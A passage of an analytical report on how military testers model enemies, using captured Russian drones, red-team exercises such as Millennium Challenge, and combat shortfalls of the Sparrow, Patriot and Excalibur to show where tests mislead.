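Testers should not wait for accurate models, because many faults have nothing to do with the enemy. The F-35's gun missed its targets because of problems with its design and installation, which would have shown up against any target. In fiscal 2025, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on a single version of the aircraft's software, none of which required knowledge of a foreign air force. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, and six were in the most serious category.

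A failure against a weak stand-in is stronger evidence than a success. If a drone can't find a radar that transmits continuously from an open field, it will probably not find one that hides. This reasoning assumes that the real enemy system is harder to beat in every way that matters, which it may not be. For example, American decoys might fool a torpedo in a test even though foreign decoys would not.

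Stand-ins can also be useful for comparing designs. A surrogate that is too easy to hit may inflate the scores of two competing drones equally, in which case the better one still ranks higher. The comparison becomes misleading when the designs differ in the same respect that the stand-in misrepresents. The drone in the earlier example destroys 90 percent of radars that keep transmitting and 20 percent of those that switch off, while a rival design with a camera destroys 80 and 70 percent. The first drone scores ten points higher against a stand-in that never switches off, but the camera drone is better against real crews if more than one in six switches off its radar. Testers who don't know the true share can at least test both designs at several assumed shares and see whether the ranking changes.

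The best use of a stand-in that nobody fully trusts is probably to compare systems against it, but the F-35 program did little of this. The original plan included 18 trials in which older F-16s and F/A-18s would fly the same missions as the F-35 against the same opposition. In May 2018 DOT&E approved cutting these to two, citing cost, schedule and operational impacts, and those two did not produce enough usable data for a comparison.

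## What can captured drones and missiles tell testers?

A captured weapon lets testers replace some of the guesses in a threat model with measurements. In the best case, they can test their own weapon against a working example of the enemy's system instead of a stand-in. The remaining error comes from differences between the captured system and whatever the enemy sends next.

### American pilots in Soviet fighters

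The US Air Force secretly tested foreign aircraft in the 1960s. For its Have Doughnut project in 1968, it flew a MiG-21 that Israel had obtained from an Iraqi defector. By 1972, some F-4 crews were practicing against MiG-17s before leaving for Vietnam, according to Wings Over the Rockies' *Project CONSTANT PEG* (2022).

Heavy losses over North Vietnam had shown that American crews were losing the skill of close air combat. In response, the Air Force set up a lasting program called Constant Peg in 1977. *CONSTANT PEG*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, outlines its history. The program's squadron, the Red Eagles, flew MiG-17s, MiG-21s and later MiG-23s against visiting American crews in Nevada. By the time the program ended in 1988, the squadron had flown more than 15,000 sorties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Eagles Over Nevada*. MiGFlug, a company that sells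 flights in fighter jets, says the program trained nearly 6,000 people, or about one person for every two and a half MiG flights.

Jack Manclark, who oversaw Constant Peg from 1985 to 1987, said the aim was for crews to be able "to kill a MiG the first time they saw it" (*Project Constant Peg*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A crew that has flown against a real MiG-21 knows how tightly it turns and how hard it is to see. Estimates from photographs and radar tracks are much less reliable.

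The Red Eagles had MiGs but no manuals for them and no access to their designers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Constant Peg*, former squadron officials put the accident rate at one per 1,000 flying hours. Americans, not Soviet pilots, flew the MiGs, so Constant Peg provided much better evidence about what the aircraft could physically do than about what decisions an enemy pilot would make.

An autonomous drone carries a control policy that does some of the work a pilot would otherwise do. At least some of that policy is stored on a memory chip, and examiners may be able to copy it. Testers should therefore learn more from a captured autonomous weapon than from a captured piloted one, provided that they can read the chip and the enemy hasn't rewritten the software since.

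### From circuit boards to learned models

| Layer | What examiners can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and markings | Identify manufacturers and production dates | What the weapon uses each part for |
| Radio and navigation hardware | Measure its performance on a bench | When and how the enemy uses it |
| Firmware and stored data | Read them, unless encryption or damage prevents it | Whether later units carry the same code |
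| Learned model | Run a copy and record how it responds to images | How it responds to images nobody has tried |
| Tactics, live commands and future updates | Watch for them in combat | Nearly everything, because the drone does not contain them |

Parts are the easiest layer of a captured weapon to interpret. In April 2023, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an organization that traces weapons used in wars, found a voltage converter in a Shahed, the Iranian attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Markings showed that the converter was made between January 9 and 15 of that year. Three months after the find, the organization compared the remains of two drones with earlier wrecks and concluded that Russia had begun producing its own version, the Geran-2. Testers can use such dates to identify which version they have and its maximum age.

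Ukrainian military intelligence has identified more than 5,000 foreign components in over 200 Russian weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*. Much of this work supports sanctions, and testers can learn little about how a drone behaves from a list of chip manufacturers.

Radio and navigation hardware is more useful because engineers can measure what it does. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* explains that Russia's four-element Kometa antenna can resist three sources of satellite-navigation jamming, and the eight-element version can resist seven. A tester can build that limit into a surrogate without understanding the drone's software. But testers cannot learn from the hardware alone how the drone makes decisions. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* listed parts of a radar-detecting seeker that Russia had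 begun fitting to Geran-2s so they could attack air defenses. Bench tests could show which signals the seeker picks up, but what the drone does when the radar switches off depends on its code.

Even the purpose of a part can be unclear. In early October 2026, Ukrainian intelligence said an American-made sensor in the jet-powered Geran-4 reduced gyroscope drift and improved autonomous navigation (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*). Two weeks later, researchers at a Defense Ministry institute showed a reporter what appears to be the same kind of sensor, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. They suspected it could keep a drone on course under jamming, but were still investigating its purpose and whether Russia might use it widely (Laichter, 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*).

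Examiners can answer such questions from the firmware if the memory survives and they can read it. If the computer is encrypted but still works, they can feed it camera images and record its steering commands.

A learned model is hard to interpret even when examiners have all of it. The V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, is said to run a trained version of YOLOv5, a publicly available neural network that finds objects in images. Examiners who recovered its weights could run an exact copy. But the weights are millions of numbers from which examiners can't simply read the network's rules, so they would have to test it on images of trucks from different angles, in snow or under netting, and see which ones it detects. A list of its target categories shows what the developers trained it to find, which may differ from what it actually detects. Separate code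 decides which of several detected trucks to attack, and examiners would have to test that too.

Many Gerans now carry radios that relay signals from one drone to the next, so an operator watching live video can redirect them in flight. The operator's decisions are part of the control policy, but testers can't recover them from the wreckage.

### How sure are examiners about autonomy?

Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots, has been found in at least four types of Russian weapon, including the new S-71M cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile. That caution is sensible, because the same computer can help a missile navigate, keep it locked on a target that a person chose, or select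 a target without a person.

Ukrainian intelligence was more definite about the V2U. In June 2025 it called autonomous search and target selection the drone's key feature, according to Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that the drone could do this if its developers had trained the models effectively, which testers cannot determine from a photograph of a circuit board.

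Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous" system. Her best evidence is a change in hardware. V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile-phone networks, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. A drone without a communication link cannot have a remote pilot, but it doesn't necessarily select targets. The earliest Gerans also had no link and flew to coordinates programmed before launch.

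The evidence for swarming is weaker. Bondar suggests that V2Us may recognize each other by the distinctive markings on their wings, but she says this is an inference. She also describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as a sign that the group was making decisions, but V2Us recovered in the next two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected the seven.

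Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, of a Ukrainian state institute that tests weapons, gave a different account at a press conference reported in LB.ua's *How Russia is modernising the weapons used in attacks on civilians* (2026). He said that V2Us had worked with a reconnaissance drone that designated targets and relayed signals, and that two V2Us crashed after Ukrainian forces shot down the reconnaissance drone. A fully autonomous drone should not need the relay. LB.ua does not date the crashes, so Zaruba may have been describing an early version. If both accounts are right, the V2U is an airframe that has carried several control policies, and a tester would need a separate threat model for each.

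The published evidence is strongest for the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. On July 6, 2026, one exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, lists what Ukrainian examiners found in that drone and others like it:

- They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
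- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Its Jetson module was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation.
- The code showed what kinds of targets the developers had trained it to recognize.

The missing antennas and radio silence suggest that no one was piloting the drone remotely. The code is evidence that it did not simply fly to fixed coordinates, a possibility that the V2U's missing modem left open. The examiners believe that an operator sent the drone to the gas station and that it then selected an object there, probably a propane tank. The case still depends heavily on Ukrainian officials, who showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones. The *Times* article does not show the drone that killed the three people.

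That drone never reached a tank because it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Someone who had read its target list beforehand would have known what it was looking for, but not where it would explode.

### Old versions and unrepresentative wrecks

A captured drone shows testers only one version of a design from one date. In April 2026 Bondar described a Molniya that followed a target by contrast and motion after its operator locked it on, without classifying the target. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia in May. A threat model based on the April description could have been accurate for most Molniyas but wrong about the autonomous ones within weeks. Knowing how long any test result stays valid is a larger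 problem when drones change this quickly.

Examiners also have to judge whether an unusual wreck is a one-off. In November 2023 a Geran appeared with a phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. According to CSIS, almost all Gerans had a more developed version of this by June 2025. Another Geran reportedly carried a Starlink satellite terminal in September 2024, but that never became standard. When each first appeared, a tester would have had little basis for deciding which to build into a surrogate.

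Damage also makes it harder to tell what a captured weapon carried. Zaruba's institute found no trace of a camera in a damaged Geran-5, although the drone could carry two. The Russians may not have fitted any, or the crash may have destroyed them. Examiners can be more confident that a part was never fitted when it is missing from several largely intact drones.

The drones that reach a laboratory may also differ from those that reach their targets. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drones launched are a new version, and that defenders shoot down and recover 30 percent of the new drones but 90 percent of the old ones. If *s* is the new version's share of launches, and *n* and *o* are the recovery rates for new and old, then

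new version's share of recovered drones = *sn* / [*sn* + (1 − *s*)*o*] = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 8 percent

The defenders collect 72 old drones and 6 new ones. Of the 22 that get through, 14 are new. The new version does most of the damage but is rare in the collection because the defenses work badly against it. Examiners can partly correct for this by counting fragments at impact sites, although a drone that exploded as intended leaves less to study.

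An enemy who expects to lose equipment can also plant misleading evidence. CSIS reports that some Geran drones were flying with decoy missiles within four months of the first Geran carrying an air-to-air missile. Similarly, a drone's software could contain target categories that the drone never uses, though the published examinations describe no such categories.

### Secrecy and sharing

The Red Eagles moved their MiGs indoors, or flew them, when American intelligence calculated that no Soviet satellite would be overhead. Visiting crews promised in writing to keep quiet. The secrecy kept the program's findings useful, because Soviet designers might have changed the aircraft if they had known which ones the Americans were studying.

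Russia knows that most of its Gerans come down on Ukrainian territory, so Ukraine can hardly hide that it captures them. It can hide what its examiners have learned, but only until its forces use that knowledge. One researcher told Laichter that the Russians introduce other technologies when they see a drone becoming less effective. Ukraine can often tell from these changes which of its defenses had been working.

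In June 2026 Ukraine opened TrophyLab, a platform for sharing research on captured weapons (Höller, 2026, *Ukraine launches ‘TrophyLab’ platform to share captured Russian weapons with allies*). By mid-October it had admitted 376 foreign companies and agencies and held samples of more than 200 items, including a Kinzhal missile and a T-90M tank (Chapple, 2026, *Trophylab*). Users can apply to receive hardware and test it until it is destroyed. The platform checks the results they upload before publishing them to other users. Government agencies can join only if they are from one of 28 countries that have signed security and other agreements with Ukraine.

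Sharing gives more laboratories a chance to find mistakes and lets them compare units from different batches. It also gives Russia more chances to learn what they know. The allies could sensibly share hardware measurements widely and restrict findings about software, which an enemy can change more easily. They already restrict some material. In April 2026, SAG-U / NSATU's *Weekly Ukraine Insights Bulletin* (2026), from the American and NATO support missions for Ukraine, announced short guides to the Geran-2 and Geran-3 for a limited group of allies.

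Combat data can show some of the behavior that is missing from wreckage. In January 2026 Ukraine and the American software company Palantir launched the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers train and test AI for interceptor drones on battlefield data, as Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Such recordings may show when drones turn, circle or break off, across far more flights than any test range could stage. But they show only how Russian systems behaved against Ukrainian defenses, so an ally with a different interceptor would still have to guess how the Russians would respond to it.

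## Why do red teams so often fight like their own side?

A red team is a group that plays the enemy in a test or exercise. It can make decisions that testers cannot infer from wreckage, such as when to hide and how many drones to sacrifice. But its members usually come from the side running the test. The Red Eagles, for example, were American pilots who flew real MiGs.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an enemy thinks, equips itself and fights as one's own side would. Intelligence analysts have worried about it for decades. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer (1999) describes it as filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the United States would do. He cites the many American analysts who dismissed evidence of a nuclear test site in South Africa in 1977 because they could see no enemy against whom the country could use a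 bomb. Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into a foreign government may have no alternative to mirror-imaging, but warns against putting much confidence in the result.

Even experts on an adversary can expect it to fight as their own side would. In an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016), the CIA analyst Jack Davis recalls that the agency's Middle East specialists judged war unlikely in October 1973, although they knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilizing. They assumed that Egypt would first spend several years rebuilding its air force. President Sadat instead planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles, and his government encouraged the mistaken assumption. The analysts knew the missiles existed but expected Egypt to deal with Israeli aircraft as an air power would.

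### Four causes of a weak red team

Some red teams don't know enough about the enemy, and better intelligence helps them. Others know how the enemy fights but have their own army's training and equipment. *Simulated Enemy, Real Pressure* (Marquis, 2025) describes American soldiers dressed in black playing the enemy for American and allied units at Saber Junction 25, an exercise in Germany in September 2025. China's training centers broadly resemble the American ones, according to the US Army's T2COM (2026), except that the Chinese call their simulated enemy "Blue".

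A full-time opposing force can partly overcome this. At the National Training Center in California, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy all year and actually jams visiting brigades' radios. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that these brigades struggle to keep fighting on backup systems once their networks fail.

Safety rules, schedule rules and pressure for a favorable result can also weaken a red team, however well it understands the enemy. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which American forces sank four Japanese carriers, Japanese officers rehearsed the battle in a game that ended with several of their own carriers sunk. The umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002).

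Better intelligence would not have helped the Japanese, whose red team had already found the problem.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge from July 24 to August 15, 2002, at a cost of $250 million. About 13,500 people took part at live training sites and in linked computer simulations. In the scenario, set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 played the United States and a Red team of 90 played an unnamed country that most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. The command wanted to test ideas for winning wars quickly, including an intelligence system meant to help predict how an enemy would react.

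Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. After Blue issued an ultimatum ending in a demand for surrender, he decided to strike first. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes how Red launched missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed the fleet. Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes.

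Van Riper had also organized his forces to avoid American eavesdropping. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signaled to aircraft with flashing lights. Yet when some members of the exercise's control group modeled the bombing of Red's communications, they assumed that its commanders would switch to cell phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) identifies this as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will act as one's own side would, and writes that it took detailed briefings to correct.

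The control group then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, it arrived at this number by working out the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. His report, partly declassified in 2024, lists many other interventions:

| What the controllers did | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Barred Red from starting major attacks at night | Blue had too few staff to operate around the clock |
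| Made Red switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could destroy them | Blue had not cleared the way for a landing by live troops |
| Had Red's troops surrender two of four islands | Blue lacked the forces to take all four |
| Supplied the location of Red's commander every day until a planned raid killed him | Blue's sensors could not find him |

Blue also fired 67 more missile-defense interceptors than it could have had in 2007. From July 29 the exercise director sent instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper soon stepped down as commander.

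General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise at a Pentagon briefing that September, arguing that Van Riper had treated it as a contest when its purpose was to try out concepts. Transport aircraft for the live landing were available for only 36 hours, so the organizers could not let Red delay it. Kernan also gives reasons to doubt the naval result in Kernan and Cash (2002), *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. The real ships had to stay in designated training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match them. In a war, the Navy would have stayed over the horizon. The organizers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defense systems, which had been firing at commercial traffic.

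These objections are substantial. Van Riper had already replied to a related one, that the simulation did not let Blue shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer reassessed the damage without those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. But the reassessment did not correct for the fleet's position or its disabled defenses, so the attack is weak evidence of how many ships a real enemy would have sunk.

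The attack is better evidence about Blue's planning. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments and could see both sides' preparations, admitted that Blue's staff had no idea it was coming. Before the exercise, an intelligence summary had noted signs that Red was training to hit an important American ship with air- and surface-launched weapons almost simultaneously.

Kernan's explanation for banning chemical weapons shows how a practical limit can distort a test. He said that American troops in a real war would have waited for the chemicals to clear or landed elsewhere, but the exercise had no time for either. The exercise director, however, had told Van Riper that a chemical attack didn't fit the character he was playing. Van Riper answered that the profile he had received clearly included it. Anyone relying on the director's explanation could mistake a time limit for evidence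 that the enemy would not use chemical weapons.

Kernan denied at the briefing that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand. His command's final report, which was unavailable to the public for years, came closer to Van Riper's view. In the abstract, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the experiment the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. But in a passage Zenko quotes, the command conceded that controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. The command also acknowledged that rule changes might have given Blue an advantage, and that Red's first attack succeeded largely because Blue stuck to familiar American tactics.

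Van Riper already thought the concepts were dangerous and set out to beat them. Refloating the ships was reasonable because live troops were waiting, and Zenko defended the decision in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review. The mistake was to treat what happened afterward as evidence that the concepts worked against a thinking enemy.

### Ukrainian operators in Estonia

In May 2025, more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, had "destroyed" 17 armored vehicles and made 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. An Estonian who led the opposing drone force said his force had put two battalions out of action in a day.

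The two claims are hard to compare. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so whether these losses would stop two battalions depends on how the umpires decide that a unit can no longer fight. The published figures also appear to come largely from people who played the enemy. A simulated strike counts as a hit even though the drone didn't have to get through real jamming and its warhead didn't have to work.

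The account still suggests that the Ukrainians' recent combat experience helped them. NATO troops reportedly moved in the open and left vehicles and tents without camouflage, and the Ukrainians knew how to exploit this. But the exercise also used Delta, Ukrainian software that combines sightings of enemy forces and speeds up strikes. To separate the effect of experience from that of the tools, the organizers would have needed a second team, without combat experience, using the same drones and software against the same troops.

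Ukrainian veterans also bring Ukrainian habits. They know Russian drones mainly from being attacked by them, and presumably attacked the NATO force as they would attack a Russian one. They can show a NATO army that it is too easy to see, but they are a less reliable guide to what a Russian commander would do next.

### Red teams made of software

A developer can also write or train a program to play the enemy. The program can try millions of attacks, but it is built on its makers' data, simulator and ideas of sensible behavior.

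Suppose an American company trains a simulated drone swarm to attack ships. Its engineers award the swarm 50 points for each hit and deduct 10 for each drone lost. An attack that loses 20 drones for three hits scores 150 − 200 = −50, so the swarm learns to avoid such attacks. If the enemy's drones are cheap enough that each loss deducts only one point, the same attack scores 150 − 20 = 130. The simulated swarm will hold back where the real one would keep attacking, and a defensive weapon tested against it will pass without ever facing an enemy willing to exhaust the weapon's ammunition.

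The simulator also imposes limits. A program trained on an empty sea cannot learn to hide among fishing boats. In Millennium Challenge, Kernan dismissed the simulated ships' attacks on commercial traffic as unrealistic. He was probably right about crewed ships, but anyone testing an autonomous weapon would need to find out whether it would attack commercial traffic, and whether an enemy could provoke it into doing so.

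As with target drones, a company that chooses its own simulated enemy has a reason to pick one that its weapon can beat.

Several red-team programs should catch more than one, provided that their blind spots differ. Let *c* be the chance that an enemy tactic lies outside something that all the programs share, such as the simulator. Let *m* be the chance that any one program misses the tactic for its own reasons. Then, if those other reasons are independent,

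chance that all *n* programs miss it = *c* + (1 − *c*)*mⁿ*

With *c* at 20 percent and *m* at 12.5 percent, a single program misses the tactic 30 percent of the time. Two programs both miss it about 21 percent of the time, and five all miss it about 20 percent of the time. If the five programs shared nothing, that last figure would be about 0.2 percent. After the second program, a second simulator, built by people who have not seen the first, would be a better use of the money than a third program.

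Even separate teams tend to make related mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defense problem. In a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

### Making red teams more independent

Outsiders can notice assumptions that specialists share. Heuer describes a CIA office that had three accomplished analysts who worked on other countries review each research report. He thought they were better at finding hidden assumptions because they had not been immersed in the subject, but he gives no measured success rate. The National Academies note that Admiral David Jeremiah endorsed red-team analysis in his official review after American intelligence failed to foresee India's 1998 nuclear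 test.

But outsiders need the authority to stand by their judgment. In two successive weeks in 1973, the head of the intelligence community's warning committee considered issuing a warning about the Middle East. According to Davis, he deferred both times to the CIA's regional experts because they knew so much more than he did.

Free play lets a red team find weaknesses that the organizers did not plan to examine, as Van Riper's team did in its first attack. It is also expensive when thousands of soldiers are waiting. Kernan said he would prefer to explore new concepts in simulation, where organizers can stop, reset and try again. Organizers could let the red team play freely in simulation first and save the live troops for a scripted exercise, as long as they reported the two sets of results separately.

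Separate funding would make a red team less afraid of embarrassing the people who pay for the weapon. The evidence for this is indirect, and Millennium Challenge suggests separate funding would not be enough. Kernan chose a well-known critic to command Red, but his own organization developed the concepts, ran the exercise and decided who had won. An independent red team also needs umpires who don't work for the weapon's developer, and the right to publish its objections alongside the official result.

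Even an excellent red team cannot reveal a capability that nobody on its side has imagined or learned of. Before Millennium Challenge, Van Riper's staff had to provide detailed evidence for every capability they wanted. This sensible rule stopped them from inventing impossible weapons, but it also excluded any secret that American intelligence had missed. Red surprised Blue with a new combination of missiles, aircraft and boats that both sides knew about.

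Testers can prepare for some unknown capabilities without identifying them. Heuer suggests imagining that a perfect source has said an assumption is false, then working out how that could be true. A test director could similarly let the red team detect an autonomous weapon at twice the expected range, without explaining how. The trial would show how much damage such a surprise could do, but not whether the enemy can achieve it.

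## Which weapons did well in tests and failed against a real enemy?

Only combat shows a weapon's success rate against the real enemy. Comparing that rate with earlier test results gives a rough idea of how misleading the tests' stand-ins for the enemy were. The comparison is imprecise because weapons also do worse in war for reasons unrelated to the enemy, such as hard wear and bad weather.

### The Sparrow over North Vietnam

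The AIM-7 Sparrow is an American air-to-air missile that homes on radar waves reflected from its target. Its designers intended it for use against large bombers flying high and straight, but over North Vietnam, from 1965, American crews fired it at small MiG fighters that flew low and turned hard.

By September 1968, Navy and Air Force crews had fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles of all kinds and were getting about one kill for every ten attempts. The Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why. His team's findings, in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), divide a Sparrow shot into steps that all have to work:

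| Step | Tests of new missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's control system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew takes a valid shot | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All of them | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The missiles' success rate had already fallen from 57 to 23 percent in firings at home, with no enemy involved. Repeated flights under a fighter wore out the missiles, and the control system in newer F-4 fighters ran for only five to ten hours between failures.

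The rate fell to 13 percent in combat, mostly because many crews fired when the missile could not reach its target. It is a little unfair to blame them, because the computer that should have warned them was designed for shots at a high-flying bomber. The Sparrow also needed about five seconds to get ready and leave the aircraft, which is a long time in a turning fight.

American commanders also gave up the missile's advantage in range. It could engage an approaching fighter from up to 12 miles away, but the rules of engagement required crews to identify the target by eye first, as The National Interest's *The Air Force Was Unprepared to Dogfight in Vietnam* (2024) explains. By the time they could see a MiG, they were often too close to fire or at a bad angle.

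Testers could have expected most of what the North Vietnamese did. Fighter pilots had been turning to escape attack since the First World War. Tests against small, low-flying drones that maneuvered would have exposed much of the problem, and making crews identify the target by eye would have exposed more. Ault's team complained that the Navy's tests of new missiles did not adequately simulate the real world, and that crews lacked suitable targets to practice on.

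The remedy was slow. While the review was under way, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows in combat without a kill. It was already modifying the missile for dogfights, but the team warned that a true dogfight missile would need a new development program. CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* puts the Sparrow's hit rate at 8 percent early in the war, 11 percent in 1972–73 and 51 percent in the 1991 Gulf War. The early figure differs from the Navy's because the two counts cover different firings. A newer version of the missile accounts for some of the improvement in 1991, but the enemy had also changed.

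### Patriot and the Scuds that broke up

The US Army designed Patriot, a ground-based air-defense system, to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In the 1980s engineers adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In tests, it hit a Lance, an American battlefield missile, in 1986 and another Patriot, set up to imitate newer missiles, in 1987. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a US Army history, says the Lance test suggested that Patriot could knock a missile off course but probably not destroy its warhead. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, only three interceptors of the improved version existed, all still stenciled "experimental".

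Iraq's al-Hussein was a Soviet Scud with longer fuel tanks and a lighter warhead, which roughly doubled its range. It also came down faster than the original and was less stable. It usually broke up on the way down, and the warhead spiraled ahead of a stream of debris, so five missiles could look like fifteen on radar. The debris acted as decoys and the spiraling as an evasive maneuver, though Iraqi engineers had intended neither. American crews launched 158 Patriots during the Gulf War, at least 45 percent of them at debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

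How many Scuds Patriot stopped is still disputed. In March 1991 the Army claimed success in 96 percent of engagements, then lowered the figure to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992. It had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in only 25 percent. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* found strong evidence of success in about 9 percent, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. The true rate may be higher, because often nobody had collected enough evidence to tell.

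Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of MIT, examined television footage of 27 to 29 of the roughly 44 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) point out in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* that this contradicts the Army's 59 percent success rate. That rate implies 18 failures in 44 engagements, but Postol and Lewis counted at least 26. The two results would conflict even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement without usable footage.

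At a congressional hearing in 1992, the physicist Peter Zimmerman argued that such footage was bound to mislead. A television camera takes 30 frames a second, and he calculated that a Scud moves 35 meters between frames, so the film would show Patriot exploding behind a Scud it had hit. This objection is fair when the gap on film is small. But Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. By Zimmerman's figure, the delay between frames can explain at most 35 meters of that gap, which leaves a miss of 70 meters or more. Patriot had to explode within about 10 meters to do damage. When the explosion hid the Scud on film, Postol and Lewis followed the warhead down and looked for a flash on the ground.

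Another witness, Charles Zraket, said so many intact warheads should have devastated the cities below. But according to the committee, many of the Scuds the Army counted as destroyed came down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated areas.

Sullivan and colleagues checked the method used to analyze the videos, though not the tapes themselves, and concluded that Patriot had very probably performed very poorly. Their case is convincing, but nobody can give an exact success rate. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach external ones for fear of shutting the system down. The Army's program office and the manufacturer, Raytheon, then scored Patriot's performance, and both had reasons to want a high success rate.

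A software error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on February 25, 1991. Patriot's computer made a small error in converting time, which grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and its radar was searching for the Scud almost 700 meters from the correct position. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that two weeks earlier Israel had told the Army that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours, but Army officials assumed that other users did not run their systems that long. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have removed the error.

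The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, but a better interceptor took much longer. Patriot's successor missile destroys its target by hitting it directly. The Army began work on that concept in 1983, but the Pentagon did not select a design until 1994, according to CSIS.

### GPS-guided weapons under Russian jamming

Excalibur is a GPS-guided artillery shell. GPS signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out, as engineers had known for decades. American troops had used the shell in Iraq and Afghanistan, where their enemies could do little jamming.

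In Ukraine, Excalibur shells hit their targets more than half the time in early 2023. Within months the hit rate fell below 10 percent, and a confidential Ukrainian assessment blamed Russian jamming, according to TurDef. After Ukraine reported the problem, the United States stopped sending the shells. The Washington Post, which revealed the assessments, reported that Ukraine had stopped using some types of Western weapons.

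The early results were accurate, but they measured the Excalibur shell against an army that had not yet responded to it. The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine* reports that both Excalibur and the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, an aircraft bomb mounted on a rocket, lost effectiveness as Russian forces adapted. A few months of combat are usually better evidence than any range trial, but even they were a poor guide to performance over the rest of the year.

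The air-dropped version of the same small bomb, the GBU-39, also uses GPS but hit nearly 90 percent of its targets despite the jamming, according to The Aviationist's *US-made GBU-39 SDB Glide Bomb is Beating Russian Jamming In Ukraine* (2024). Perhaps the aircraft gives the bomb a more accurate starting position, so that it depends less on satellites. A tester who used one version's results to predict the other's could easily have been wrong.

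Better tests could have shown how the shell behaved under heavy jamming, but they are awkward to arrange in peacetime because jamming GPS over a range can also disrupt nearby airliners and phones. Testers would also have had to assume the right strength and number of jammers. Ukrainian forces partly solved the problem by attacking the jammers, a remedy no shell designer could have supplied.

### Western drones in Ukraine

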